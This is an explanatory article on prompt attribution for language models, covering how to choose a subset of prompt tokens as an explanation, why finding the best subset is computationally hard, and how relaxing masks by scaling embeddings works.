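# Choosing a subset of prompt tokens as an explanation: why the search is hard, and what relaxation and rounding do to the answer

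## What it means to explain an output by a subset of prompt tokens

Prompt attribution is the task of finding which parts of a prompt led a language model to its output. Some attribution methods give every part of the prompt a score. Others select a small set of parts, often called a rationale, to explain the output. For example, a developer investigating a chatbot's harmful reply might learn from a rationale that four words in a long prompt were enough to produce it.

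Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes from the embeddings a probability for every token that could come next. To write a longer reply it adds one token and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole output $y=(y_1,\dots,y_L)$ given a prompt $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is therefore a product:

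$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

A mask is a list $m=(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ with one entry per prompt token. An entry of 1 keeps the token and an entry of 0 removes it, and $x_m$ is the resulting prompt. For example, if each word in the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient" is one token, the mask (0,0,0,0,0,1,0,0,1) leaves only "doctor" and "patient".

Before looking for a good mask, an analyst has to decide what the mask should explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) recommends that analysts state which output they are explaining, which features may receive credit, and what the calculation conditions on. The conditioning matters because, in the product above, the earlier output tokens stay in place when the prompt changes. If the story's first sentence already mentions a doctor, the model can draw on that sentence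 for everything after it, so removing "doctor" from the prompt lowers the later factors less than one might expect.

### The keep question and the remove question

One way to define a good explanation is to ask which few tokens, kept alone, still make the model give its original output. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, posed this keep question for a single predicted token: find the smallest subset of the context from which the model still predicts the same token. In mask notation, with $v$ ranging over the vocabulary,

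$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_i m_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_{v}\,p(v\mid x_m)=y.$$

Their opening example is a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. To explain the word "constitutionality", their method kept "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", and dropped "on Tuesday".

The constraint requires only that the original token remain the most probable, so its probability may fall from 0.9 to 0.4. Several subsets may tie for smallest, and Vafa and colleagues ask for only one of them. A softer version of the problem minimises $\lambda\sum_i m_i-\log p(y\mid x_m)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each kept token. Vafa and colleagues prefer the hard constraint because the soft one sometimes yields an empty explanation, which happens when the penalty is large enough that keeping no tokens minimises the objective. Another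 option is to fix a budget of $k$ tokens and look for the subset of that size that gives the original output the highest probability.

The remove question runs the other way and asks which few tokens, when removed, most reduce the probability of the original output. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, a paper first posted as *XPROMPT* (2024), put it for a whole generated reply:

$$\max_{m\in\{0,1\}^n}\ p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i=n-k.$$

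Here the explanation is the $k$ tokens the mask removes, marked by zeros, and the mask keeps the other $n-k$. For the story prompt, the explanation "doctor" and "patient" corresponds to the mask (1,1,1,1,1,0,1,1,0). If the same two words answered the keep question, every 0 and 1 in the mask would be swapped. Anyone who compares code or results across papers has to check whether 0 or 1 marks the explanation.

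The story prompt comes from Chang and colleagues, who use it to show why tokens must be removed jointly. A simpler method removes one token at a time and records each drop in probability. Removing "doctor" leaves "patient" to suggest a medical story, and removing "patient" leaves "doctor" to do the same, so both words receive low scores. Chang and colleagues argue that this method would rank "his" highest. "Doctor" and "patient" interact, which means that the effect of removing them together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

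Redundancy of this sort also gives the keep question and the remove question different answers. If a prompt states the same fact twice, the smallest sufficient subset contains only one copy, but both copies must be removed to destroy the answer. The same difference appears in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts in which people marked the evidence for each answer. The marked passages were usually enough to support the answer but did not always cover all the evidence, and for some datasets the team collected a further, exhaustive set of markings.

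### Scoring a mask

DeYoung and colleagues also proposed the two metrics that most later work uses. Sufficiency measures how much probability the original answer loses when only the explanation remains. Comprehensiveness measures how much it loses when the explanation is removed. Both are meant to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the model relied on those tokens. An explanation that people find plausible may fail that test. Chang and colleagues add a probability ratio for the remove question. The example below calculates all three metrics for an invented case in which the full prompt gives the answer a probability of 0.80.

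| Measure | Formula | Example | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_m)$, where $m$ keeps only the explanation | 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 | lower |
| Comprehensiveness | $p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_m)$, where $m$ removes the explanation | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | higher |
| Probability ratio | $p(y\mid x_m)\,/\,p(y\mid x)$, where $m$ removes the explanation | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | lower |

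The first two formulas are the same subtraction applied to opposite masks, so one score should be low and the other high. A mask's fit is how well it does on whichever of the two questions we are asking.

For a single prompt, comprehensiveness and the probability ratio always rank masks in the same order, because $p(y\mid x)$ does not change. The ratio is more convenient for long outputs. If a model gives each of 100 output tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole output has a probability of about 0.00003, and no mask can lower it by more than that. A ratio of 0.25 means that the output keeps a quarter of its original probability, regardless of its length.

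A ratio also needs a baseline. Chang and colleagues removed three tokens at random from prompts to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2 and found average ratios between 0.842 and 0.958 on three datasets. Their own method reached 0.549 on the dataset where random removal gave 0.842. Sufficiency can be negative when the model gives its answer a higher probability from the kept tokens than from the full prompt. The discarded text may have contained evidence against the answer, or the model may respond oddly to fragments.

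### What takes a removed token's place

None of these formulas settles what "remove" means in practice. A language model needs some input, and the removal rule decides what the model receives where the token used to be. There are four common rules:

- Deletion takes the token out and closes the gap, so that every later token moves forward.
- The zero-vector rule keeps the position but replaces the token's embedding with zeros, a value that belongs to no word.
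- The mask-token rule inserts a special placeholder. Some models learn such a placeholder in training, but many text generators have none.
- Blocked attention leaves the token where it is and stops every other position from drawing on it. (Attention is the mechanism by which the computation at one position uses information from others.)

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared these rules in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models commonly used for classification, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They repeated the training ten times per condition with different random seeds. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, using the same selection for every rule, and measured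 how far accuracy fell.

Blocked attention and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, the zero vector reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. With RoBERTa on the same task, deletion reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. A fifth rule, which fills the gaps with words from another language model and averages over the results, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

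The experiment measured accuracy, not which tokens a search would select under each rule. Still, a search ranks masks by the model's output on $x_m$, and that output evidently depends on the removal rule as well as on the missing words. The best mask under deletion may not be the best under blocked attention, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states the removal rule.

### Prompts with holes

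These differences arise because a model is ordinarily trained on complete text. A prompt with half its words missing is unlike anything in that training, so the model's response can be close to arbitrary.

Vafa and colleagues explain what the response ought to be. Suppose a model has to predict the third token from the first alone. The correct probability averages over everything the second token might have been:

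$$p(y_3\mid y_1)=\sum_{v}p(y_3\mid y_1,\,y_2=v)\;p(y_2=v\mid y_1).$$

With many missing tokens, the sum has far too many terms to compute, so in practice people feed the model only the fragment and hope that its output is close to the sum. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the output was not close. When the model received the single token "the" at any position other than the first, its top prediction for the next token was "the" again.

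In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues used an artificial language for which the right answer is known. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and a last digit that records whether 0s or 1s were in the majority. A model given only a few of the digits should predict the last one with little confidence. They trained one model in the normal way and another with random tokens hidden during training. Both predicted complete strings equally well, but the normally trained model's predictions on partial strings were far too confident. Good performance on full prompts therefore doesn't show that a model makes sensible predictions on the fragments an explanation method feeds it.

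Hase and colleagues object to explanations that depend on inputs unlike the training data, because readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from that data. They think the familiar complaint, that one cannot tell whether performance drops because information is missing or because the input looks strange, does not go far enough. For one particular trained model, the cause is clearly that someone replaced the features. They imagine a BERT model that learns to rate the sentiment of single words, and an analyst who replaces the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. That output comes largely from the random initial weights and from settings the designer chose, so two training runs on the same data could give different explanations for reasons unrelated to language.

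The odd behaviour is still a fact about the model, and it is what interests someone who studies how the model fails on damaged input. But it does not help a user who wants to know which words mattered in an intact prompt.

### Training on masked inputs

The remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs as well. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a second copy of every example, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens. Averaged over six datasets, accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points. Accuracy on masked inputs improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. With 80 percent of the tokens removed, a gap of 2.23 points remained between blocked attention and the zero vector.

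The training also changed the explanation scores, mostly for the worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best of a batch of random masks had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on the ordinary model and 31.6 on the retrained one. On SNLI, the corresponding sufficiency rose from −1.5 to 15.4, though it changed little on other datasets. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the metrics too easy to satisfy, since it takes little to push the model's probability to 0 or 1. That fits the SNLI result, but the drop in comprehensiveness is harder to interpret, because a model that copes better with missing words also loses less probability when they are removed.

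Vafa and colleagues independently developed a similar remedy for text generation, called word dropout. Half the time, they trained on the full context. The other half, they drew a size uniformly between 1 and the sequence length, then a random subset of that size, and blocked attention to the other tokens. They had first considered drawing at random from all possible subsets of the context, but nearly all subsets of a long text contain about half its tokens. At GPT-2's full length of 1,024 tokens, 99 percent of the draws would keep between 464 and 560 tokens, and the chance of keeping fewer than ten is below $10^{-284}$. Explanations are short, so training this way would effectively never include contexts of similar length.

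Fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large in this way took 15 hours on one graphics processor and mostly stopped the model from repeating "the". Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, fell from 18.3 to 17.1, but the team does not count this as a real gain because their test text resembled the fine-tuning text more than GPT-2's original training data. On sentences built so that the last word depends on one much earlier word, the same greedy search needed an average of 13.1 tokens to recover the original model's prediction and 7.1 to recover the fine-tuned model's. Almost half of the tokens in the original explanation were there only because the model handled fragments badly.

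Neither team tested statistically whether masked inputs had become in-distribution for the model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) added such a test in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They observe that even models with a mask token usually train with only 12 or 15 percent of the text masked, and may lose the ability to handle the token during later fine-tuning. Their training procedure leaves half of each batch unmasked and masks the rest at a rate drawn between 0 and 100 percent. They then compare the model's internal activations on masked test inputs with those on masked validation data. This comparison can reveal a mismatch but, as they acknowledge, cannot prove that there is none.

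All three remedies rely on fine-tuning, which produces a different model, and an explanation found on the new model does not automatically hold for the old one. The remedies work if people use the fine-tuned model. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial system has to accept how it behaves on partial prompts. The evidence also comes from small models, none of them a modern chat system, so it is not known how badly current systems handle prompts with missing tokens.

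### Why a subset and not a list of scores

A list of scores keeps more detail than a subset, which is an advantage for some purposes. A subset does not rank its members, and another subset of the same size may do just as well. But a subset is a claim that anyone with access to the model can check. If a method selects "doctor" and "patient", a user can remove both words, run the model once and read off the new probability. With scores of 0.31, 0.27 and 0.22, the user must first decide where to cut the list. If the scores came from removing tokens one at a time, the top of the list may also miss words that matter only together.

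Vafa and colleagues also treat brevity as part of what makes an explanation usable, since a rationale containing the whole prompt would always be sufficient without explaining anything.

A mask with fractional entries, like a list of scores, does not specify a prompt. If the entry for "patient" is 0.4, no prompt a user could type contains four tenths of the word. Hase and colleagues use discrete masks in their own gradient-based search for a related reason: explanations are tested by keeping or removing whole tokens, so a continuous mask does not match the test conditions.

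## Why the best subset is hard to find

### Counting the candidates

The most direct method is to score every subset within the budget and keep the best one. Scoring a mask costs one forward pass, which is one run of the model on one input. The analyst supplies the original output, and a single run gives the probability of every token in it. The number of ways to choose $k$ tokens from $n$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

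The times below assume 50 forward passes a second, a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Prompt length | Budget | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 3 | 19,600 | 6.5 minutes |
| 200 tokens | 3 | 1,313,400 | 7.3 hours |
| 200 tokens | 5 | 2,535,650,040 | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 | about 8.25 trillion | about 5,200 years |

Even with a hundred graphics processors, the search in the third row would take about six days to explain one output. Chang and colleagues reject exhaustive search on long prompts for this reason.

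With a fixed budget $k$, the number of subsets is at most $n^k/k!$, which is polynomial in the prompt length $n$. The exponent is the budget, so the work can grow quickly even though computer scientists usually regard polynomial growth as manageable. Doubling the prompt length multiplies the work by about 8 when $k=3$ and by about 32 when $k=5$. With no budget, there are $2^n$ subsets, and searching them all would take around 700,000 years for even a 50-token prompt.

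The keep question often has no budget, because the analyst wants the smallest sufficient set, whatever its size. The analyst can then try all single tokens, all pairs, all triples and so on, and stop at the first sufficient set. In a 200-token prompt, this takes at most about four seconds if one token is enough. If the smallest sufficient set has five tokens, the search must first test 66 million smaller sets, which takes 15 days.

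### Why separate scores miss the best pair

One shortcut is to remove each token separately, which takes only $n$ forward passes, and select the $k$ tokens with the largest effects. This would always give the best subset if the effects added up, because the $k$ largest numbers have the largest sum.

The shortcut fails when tokens interact, as in the story prompt about the doctor and his patient. The next table uses invented numbers. The original output has a probability of 0.80, and only four of the prompt's nine words are candidates for the subset.

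| Words removed | Drop in probability | Sum of the separate drops |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.02 | |
| patient | 0.03 | |
| his | 0.10 | |
| story | 0.20 | |
| doctor, his | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| patient, his | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| doctor, story | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| patient, story | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| his, story | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| doctor, patient | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With a budget of two, choosing the words with the highest separate scores gives "his" and "story", and removing them lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50. Removing "doctor" and "patient" instead would lower it to 0.20. The difference of 0.30 is the shortfall, which is the fit of the best mask within the budget minus the fit of the mask that the method returned. The interaction between "doctor" and "patient" accounts for 0.55 of their joint effect, and neither word's separate score reflects it. They are the two lowest-scoring words in the table,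 so an analyst who chose words in order of score would have to take all four to get both. A search that adds one word at a time also ends with "his" and "story".

Testing every pair would solve this example and takes under seven minutes for 200 tokens. But interactions can involve more than two tokens. If a prompt states the same fact three times, the output may change only when all three statements are removed.

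None of this rules out a faster method, particularly for someone who can inspect the model's weights as well as run it. Complexity theory addresses that possibility.

### Which models are easy to explain

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though this hasn't been proved.

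To use these definitions, researchers turn the search for an explanation into the yes-or-no question of whether there is a sufficient set of at most $k$ features. Finding the smallest set would answer this question immediately, so if the question is hard, the search is too.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how hard such questions are for different kinds of models. Their models take binary features and give a binary output. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features' values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. They also studied the smallest number of features that must change to alter the output.

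| Problem | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient set | polynomial | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Find the fewest features to change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check whether one given set is sufficient | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |

A perceptron adds up weighted features and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the output is 1 when $4x_1+3x_2+x_3\ge 5$, and all three features equal 1. Fixing only $x_1$ is not enough, because the total would be 4 if the other two were 0. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees a total of at least 7. Because the contributions add up, we can sort the features by importance and take them from the top until the output is guaranteed.

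A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the feature's value determines which branch to follow. People often choose decision trees because they are easy to interpret, but finding the smallest sufficient set for them is NP-complete. Finding the fewest features to change is easy. An algorithm can work up from the ends of the branches, recording at each node the fewest changes that would lead to a different answer. The keep and remove questions can therefore differ in difficulty on the same model.

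For multilayer networks, even checking a proposed set is hard. If five of 200 binary features are fixed, the other 195 can take $2^{195}$ combinations of values, and the output must stay the same for all of them. This check is coNP-complete. A "no" is easy to confirm, because one combination that changes the output is enough, but no short proof of a "yes" is known in general. Finding the smallest set adds a search over sets, since there must exist a set such that, for every combination of the remaining features, the output stays the same. Problems of this "there exists, for all" form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, $\Sigma_2^p$. Finding the smallest sufficient set is among the hardest problems in this class, which researchers strongly believe are harder than any problem in NP.

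The middle row of the table is closest to the remove question. A binary feature has only one other value, so changing it means replacing it with a fixed alternative. Finding the fewest replacements that change the output is NP-complete for multilayer networks.

NP-completeness applies when the budget $k$ can be as large as $n$, so it doesn't settle how hard the search is when $k$ is small. In practice, that depends on whether the running time's exponent on the prompt length has to rise with $k$. Barceló and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with graph problems. An algorithm can decide whether some $k$ nodes touch every edge in time proportional to $2^k$ times the size of the graph, which is manageable for small $k$ even when the graph is large. Researchers widely believe that no comparable algorithm exists for deciding whether some $k$ nodes are all joined to one another by edges.

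Barceló and colleagues study the problem of changing a network's output with $k$ flips, for networks whose weights have few digits. They place it in a hierarchy of complexity classes closely related to the one used to study problems of the harder kind. The problem can be at a higher level of this hierarchy when the network has more layers. If the levels really differ, the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

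### When removed features take one fixed value

A prompt mask does not require the output to survive every possible replacement. The removal rule determines a single altered prompt, and the analyst runs the model on it once. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three meanings of "sufficient":

- Under baseline sufficiency, the removed features take one fixed value, such as the mask token, and the prediction has to stay the same.
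- Under robust sufficiency, the prediction has to stay the same for every value the removed features could take within a given range.
- Under probabilistic sufficiency, the removed features take random values from some distribution, and the prediction has to stay the same with at least a chosen probability.

Baseline sufficiency is the keep question with the mask-token rule or the zero-vector rule. Deletion and blocked attention do not replace the token with a value, but all four rules give one altered input for each mask, so a single forward pass is enough to check a set.

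For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest baseline-sufficient set is NP-complete. The robust version is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as in the earlier work, and they extend that result from binary features to continuous ones. The probabilistic version is hard for the class NP$^{\text{PP}}$. Even checking one set in this version involves counting, because one must decide whether a large enough share of the random replacements preserves the output.

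The proof for the baseline version is short, and it shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem: given a logical formula $\varphi$ with $n$ true-or-false variables, is there an assignment that makes it true? If setting every variable to true works, the answer is yes and there is nothing more to do. Otherwise, one forms a new formula,

$$\varphi'=\varphi\ \lor\ (x_1\land x_2\land\dots\land x_n),$$

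which is true if $\varphi$ is true or if all the variables are. A ReLU network can compute any such formula. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ acts as "not", for instance, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ acts as "and".

Suppose every input feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. The network outputs 1 because the second half of $\varphi'$ is true. Removing any feature makes that half false, so the output then stays at 1 only if $\varphi$ is true with the kept features set to 1 and the removed ones set to 0. A sufficient set smaller than the whole input therefore exists exactly when $\varphi$ has a solution. Any fast method for finding the smallest sufficient set could also be used to solve Boolean formulas like $\varphi$ quickly.

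Finding the best subset with a budget of $k$ tokens is at least as hard as finding the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the model has two possible outputs, and an algorithm can find the $k$ tokens that give the original output the highest probability. We could then find the smallest sufficient set by running the algorithm for $k=1,2,3$ and so on, and stopping when the original output is the more probable one. For language models, Vafa and colleagues state that the yes-or-no form of their keep question is NP-hard.

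### Coming close is hard as well

Many NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms that guarantee an answer within, say, twice the optimum. Bassan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do this for the smallest baseline-sufficient set unless P = NP. For any $\varepsilon>0$, it is NP-hard to find a baseline-sufficient set guaranteed to be within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of features. Returning the whole input already guarantees a factor of $n$. With 200 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is about 118, although the theorem concerns what happens as $n$ grows.

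Their paper gives two different exponents. The main text and one of the lemmas have $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, but the appendix restates the theorem with $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, which is much weaker. The stronger version is correct, but its printed proof has a gap. The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, where a clique is a group of nodes that are all connected to one another. The sufficient set corresponds to the nodes outside the clique. The gap is that an algorithm can get close to the smallest possible set of outside nodes and still find a clique that is far too small. Suppose a graph of 1,000 nodes has a largest clique of 100, and an algorithm finds a clique of only 10. That clique is a tenth of the best size, but it leaves 990 nodes outside, which is only 10 percent more than the minimum of 900.

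A different argument closes the gap. Take the formula $\varphi$ as before, add $m$ new variables, and build a network that outputs 1 if $\varphi$ is true or if all the new variables are 1. If $\varphi$ has a solution, the variables that are true in it form a sufficient set with at most $n$ members. If it has none, every sufficient set contains all $m$ new variables. With $n=10$ and $m=1{,}000$, the smallest set has either at most 10 members or at least 1,000, so even a very rough approximation is enough to tell whether $\varphi$ has a solution. If $m$ is a high enough power of $n$, the ratio between the two sizes is at least the total number of variables raised to the power $1-\varepsilon$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

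Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, uses the same padding to prove a result about probabilistic sufficiency. Unless satisfiability has an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish between two cases for a given decision tree and input. In the first case, some set of at most $n^{\varepsilon}$ of the $n$ features preserves the output with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In the second, even a set that preserves it with probability $\varepsilon$ needs at least $n-n^{\varepsilon}$ features, which is nearly all of them. Wäldchen and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for logical circuits, which are much more expressive than trees.

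### Adding interactions to an additive model

If interactions are what make separate scores fail, a model without them should be easy to explain. Researchers tested this idea on neural additive models, which have the form

$$F(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i),$$

where each $f_i$ is a small neural network that reads only one feature. The function $f_i$ can be as curved as one likes, but no feature influences the contribution of another.

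*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) shows how to find the smallest robustly sufficient set for such a model. Suppose $F(x)$ is positive and a negative value would change the prediction. The algorithm computes how far each feature's contribution could fall if the feature varied within the permitted range. It then sorts the features by this amount, largest first, and uses binary search to find how many it has to fix, starting from the top, to keep $F$ from becoming negative.

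This works because replacing a feature in a sufficient set with a more important one from outside it keeps the set sufficient. The corresponding swap fails in the doctor-and-patient table. "Story" has a higher separate score than "doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "story" in the best pair reduces the drop from 0.60 to 0.23. The value of "doctor" depends on whether "patient" is also in the set, so no single ranking gives the best subset for every budget.

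The algorithm makes verification queries, which are calls to a program that proves whether any input in a given range can change the output. Bassan and colleagues report that the number of queries in the binary search grows only logarithmically with the number of features, after a preparation step that handles all the features in parallel. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of queries as linear, presumably because the preparation step has to query the component for each feature. Both counts are far below the exponential number that a general network can require. Each query can still be slow, since verifying a neural network is NP-hard.

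Refaeli and colleagues then allowed small interactions between features. Each component of their models can depend on several features at once, and a model's order is the largest number of features that any component depends on. They prove that for some fixed order, finding the smallest sufficient set is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. The problem is then as hard as for an unrestricted network, even though the order stays fixed as the total number of features grows. The theorem as stated does not specify the order, so it leaves open whether interactions between pairs are enough to make the problem this hard.

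Components that share features make the best subset hard to find. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, the input has three features, $(1,0,1)$, only $x_2$ may vary, and the prediction would change if the total fell below zero.

| Value of $x_2$ | Component reading $x_1,x_2$ | Component reading $x_2,x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 either way, so fixing $x_1$ and $x_3$ is sufficient. An algorithm that computes the worst case for each component separately gets −2 for both, for a total of −4. To get the right answer, it has to use the same value of $x_2$ in both components. With many overlapping components, keeping the shared values consistent can become as hard as the original problem.

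Refaeli and colleagues also describe two ways to make the problem manageable again. The first uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which each component may take its own worst case, as if it had its own copy of $x_2$. The resulting explanation is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, but may contain more features than necessary. In the example, this definition would reject the set $\{x_1,x_3\}$. The second applies when the interactions are sparse and have limited overlap, and it finds the true smallest set. Both require knowing which features interact. The designer of an additive model decides that in advance, but a language model comes with no list of interacting features.

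### A set that cannot shrink may not be the smallest

Because the smallest set is hard to find, many papers settle for a set with no superfluous features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) describes the usual method. It starts with all the features and goes through them one by one, dropping a feature if the rest are still sufficient without it. This takes one check per feature, or $n$ forward passes for a prompt mask.

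A sufficient set is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. It is a smallest set, or cardinally minimal, if no other sufficient set has fewer members. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest.

Suppose a prompt reads "He lives in Paris, near the Eiffel Tower" and then asks which country he lives in. If the question stays in place, the word "Paris" is enough for the answer "France". "Eiffel" and "Tower" may also be enough together, but not separately. If the method reaches "Paris" first, it drops the word, because "Eiffel" and "Tower" are still enough for the answer. It then has to keep both, so it returns two words when one would have been enough. Going through the prompt in the opposite order would have left only "Paris".

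The gap can be far wider, as with a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 or if $x_2,\dots,x_{200}$ are all 1. For an input of all 1s and a baseline of 0, the smallest sufficient set is $\{x_1\}$. If the method tests $x_1$ first, it removes $x_1$ and ends with the other 199 features, none of which it can then remove.

Prompt masks have a further problem. Sufficiency with a fixed replacement is not monotone, meaning that adding tokens to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. For example, a classifier that rates the review "The film was not bad" as positive may also rate "film" alone as positive, "film bad" as negative, and "film not bad" as positive. Robust sufficiency is monotone, because fixing more features leaves fewer combinations that could change the output.

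Hase and colleagues found negative sufficiency scores on SNLI, which means that adding the remaining words to the chosen subset made the answer less likely on average.

If sufficiency were monotone, finding that a set of 20 tokens is insufficient would rule out all of its subsets too, about a million sets. Without monotonicity, any of those subsets might still be sufficient, so a search loses its main way of saving effort.

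The one-by-one deletion method also no longer guarantees a subset-minimal result. Suppose a model with three features outputs 1 only when $x_1$ is 1 and the others are 0, or when all three are 1. Starting from all 1s, removing any single feature changes the output, so the method stops immediately and returns all three, even though $x_1$ alone is sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* defines a minimal explanation as one from which no single feature can be dropped. This is equivalent to subset-minimality under the robust sufficiency used in the paper, but the two definitions differ for prompt masks. Even confirming that a set is subset-minimal can be hard. In the satisfiability construction, the full input is subset-minimal exactly when $\varphi$ has no solution.

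*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) connects this failure to the complexity results. For decision trees, a subset-minimal set can be found in polynomial time under robust sufficiency. Arenas and colleagues had shown that even this is NP-hard under probabilistic sufficiency, which is not monotone. Bassan and colleagues prove that monotonicity does hold when one asks which features matter on average over all inputs, as does a related property that limits how features combine. For a fixed dataset, these properties make it possible to find sets that are provably within a constant factor of the smallest, even for neural networks. Prompt attribution explains one output at a time, so it does not benefit from this result.

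### What the theorems do not show

If P and NP differ, the theorems rule out a fast algorithm that always succeeds, but they do not show that any particular prompt is hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* cautions that its limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods. Barceló and colleagues also list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and suggest looking for the features of a model that determine how hard it is to explain in practice.

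The proofs also rely on networks that nobody would train. In the satisfiability argument, the weights encode the logical formula, so each new formula needs a new network. Complexity classes describe how running time grows as inputs grow without limit, so they don't directly apply to a deployed language model, which is a single network with a fixed maximum prompt length. It would be more informative to know how strongly the tokens in the model's prompts interact and how many tokens each interaction involves. If most token effects are nearly additive, scoring tokens separately will work well on most prompts.

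Which hardness result applies also depends on the definition of "sufficient". The $\Sigma_2^p$ results are for explanations whose tokens preserve the model's output no matter what replaces the other tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, keeping five tokens of a 200-token prompt would leave $50{,}000^{195}$ prompts to consider. People rarely require this of a prompt explanation. For masks with a fixed removal rule, the relevant results are that finding the smallest baseline-sufficient set is NP-complete and that approximating it is hard.

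Exhaustive search is still possible when there are few subsets to test. An analyst can reduce the number by removing whole sentences instead of tokens, although the explanation is then coarser. A 200-token prompt with 20 sentences has only 15,504 sets of five sentences, which take about five minutes to test.

On longer prompts, the best subset is unknown, and so is the shortfall of any method. Comparing two methods gives only a lower bound on the shortfall of the worse one. If one method finds five tokens whose removal lowers the probability by 0.55 and another finds five that lower it by 0.40, the second has a shortfall of at least 0.15. The first method's set may be optimal, or there may be a much better set that neither method found.

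## Relaxing the mask by scaling token embeddings

Gradient descent improves a solution through many small changes, so it cannot work directly on a mask whose entries must all be 0 or 1. A relaxation makes small changes possible by letting each entry take any value from 0 to 1. In a scaling relaxation, each entry multiplies its token's embedding, so an entry of 0.3 shrinks every number in the embedding to 30 percent of its value.

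### The recipe

For the keep question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every token a mask entry $m_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each embedding $e_i$ with $\tilde e_i=m_ie_i+(1-m_i)b$, where $b$ is a fixed baseline. If $b$ is the zero vector, this only multiplies the embedding. If $b$ is the embedding of a mask token, it blends the two.
3. Run the model and compute the loss $\lambda\sum_i m_i-\log p(y\mid\tilde e)$.
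4. Run a backward pass, which computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry.
5. Move every entry a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and reset any entry that has left the range to 0 or 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss stops falling, then round the mask.

For the remove question, the loss becomes $\lambda\sum_i(1-m_i)+\log p(y\mid\tilde e)$, so the penalty falls on removed tokens.

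This relaxation is attractive because one backward pass gives the gradient for every token, however long the prompt is. One explanation still takes hundreds of forward and backward passes, according to the survey *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), and Chang and colleagues reject the approach partly for this reason. Even so, 300 optimization steps take only 600 passes, compared with 2.5 billion for testing every set of five tokens in a 200-token prompt. The analyst also needs the model's weights, because a commercial system that only returns text provides no gradients.

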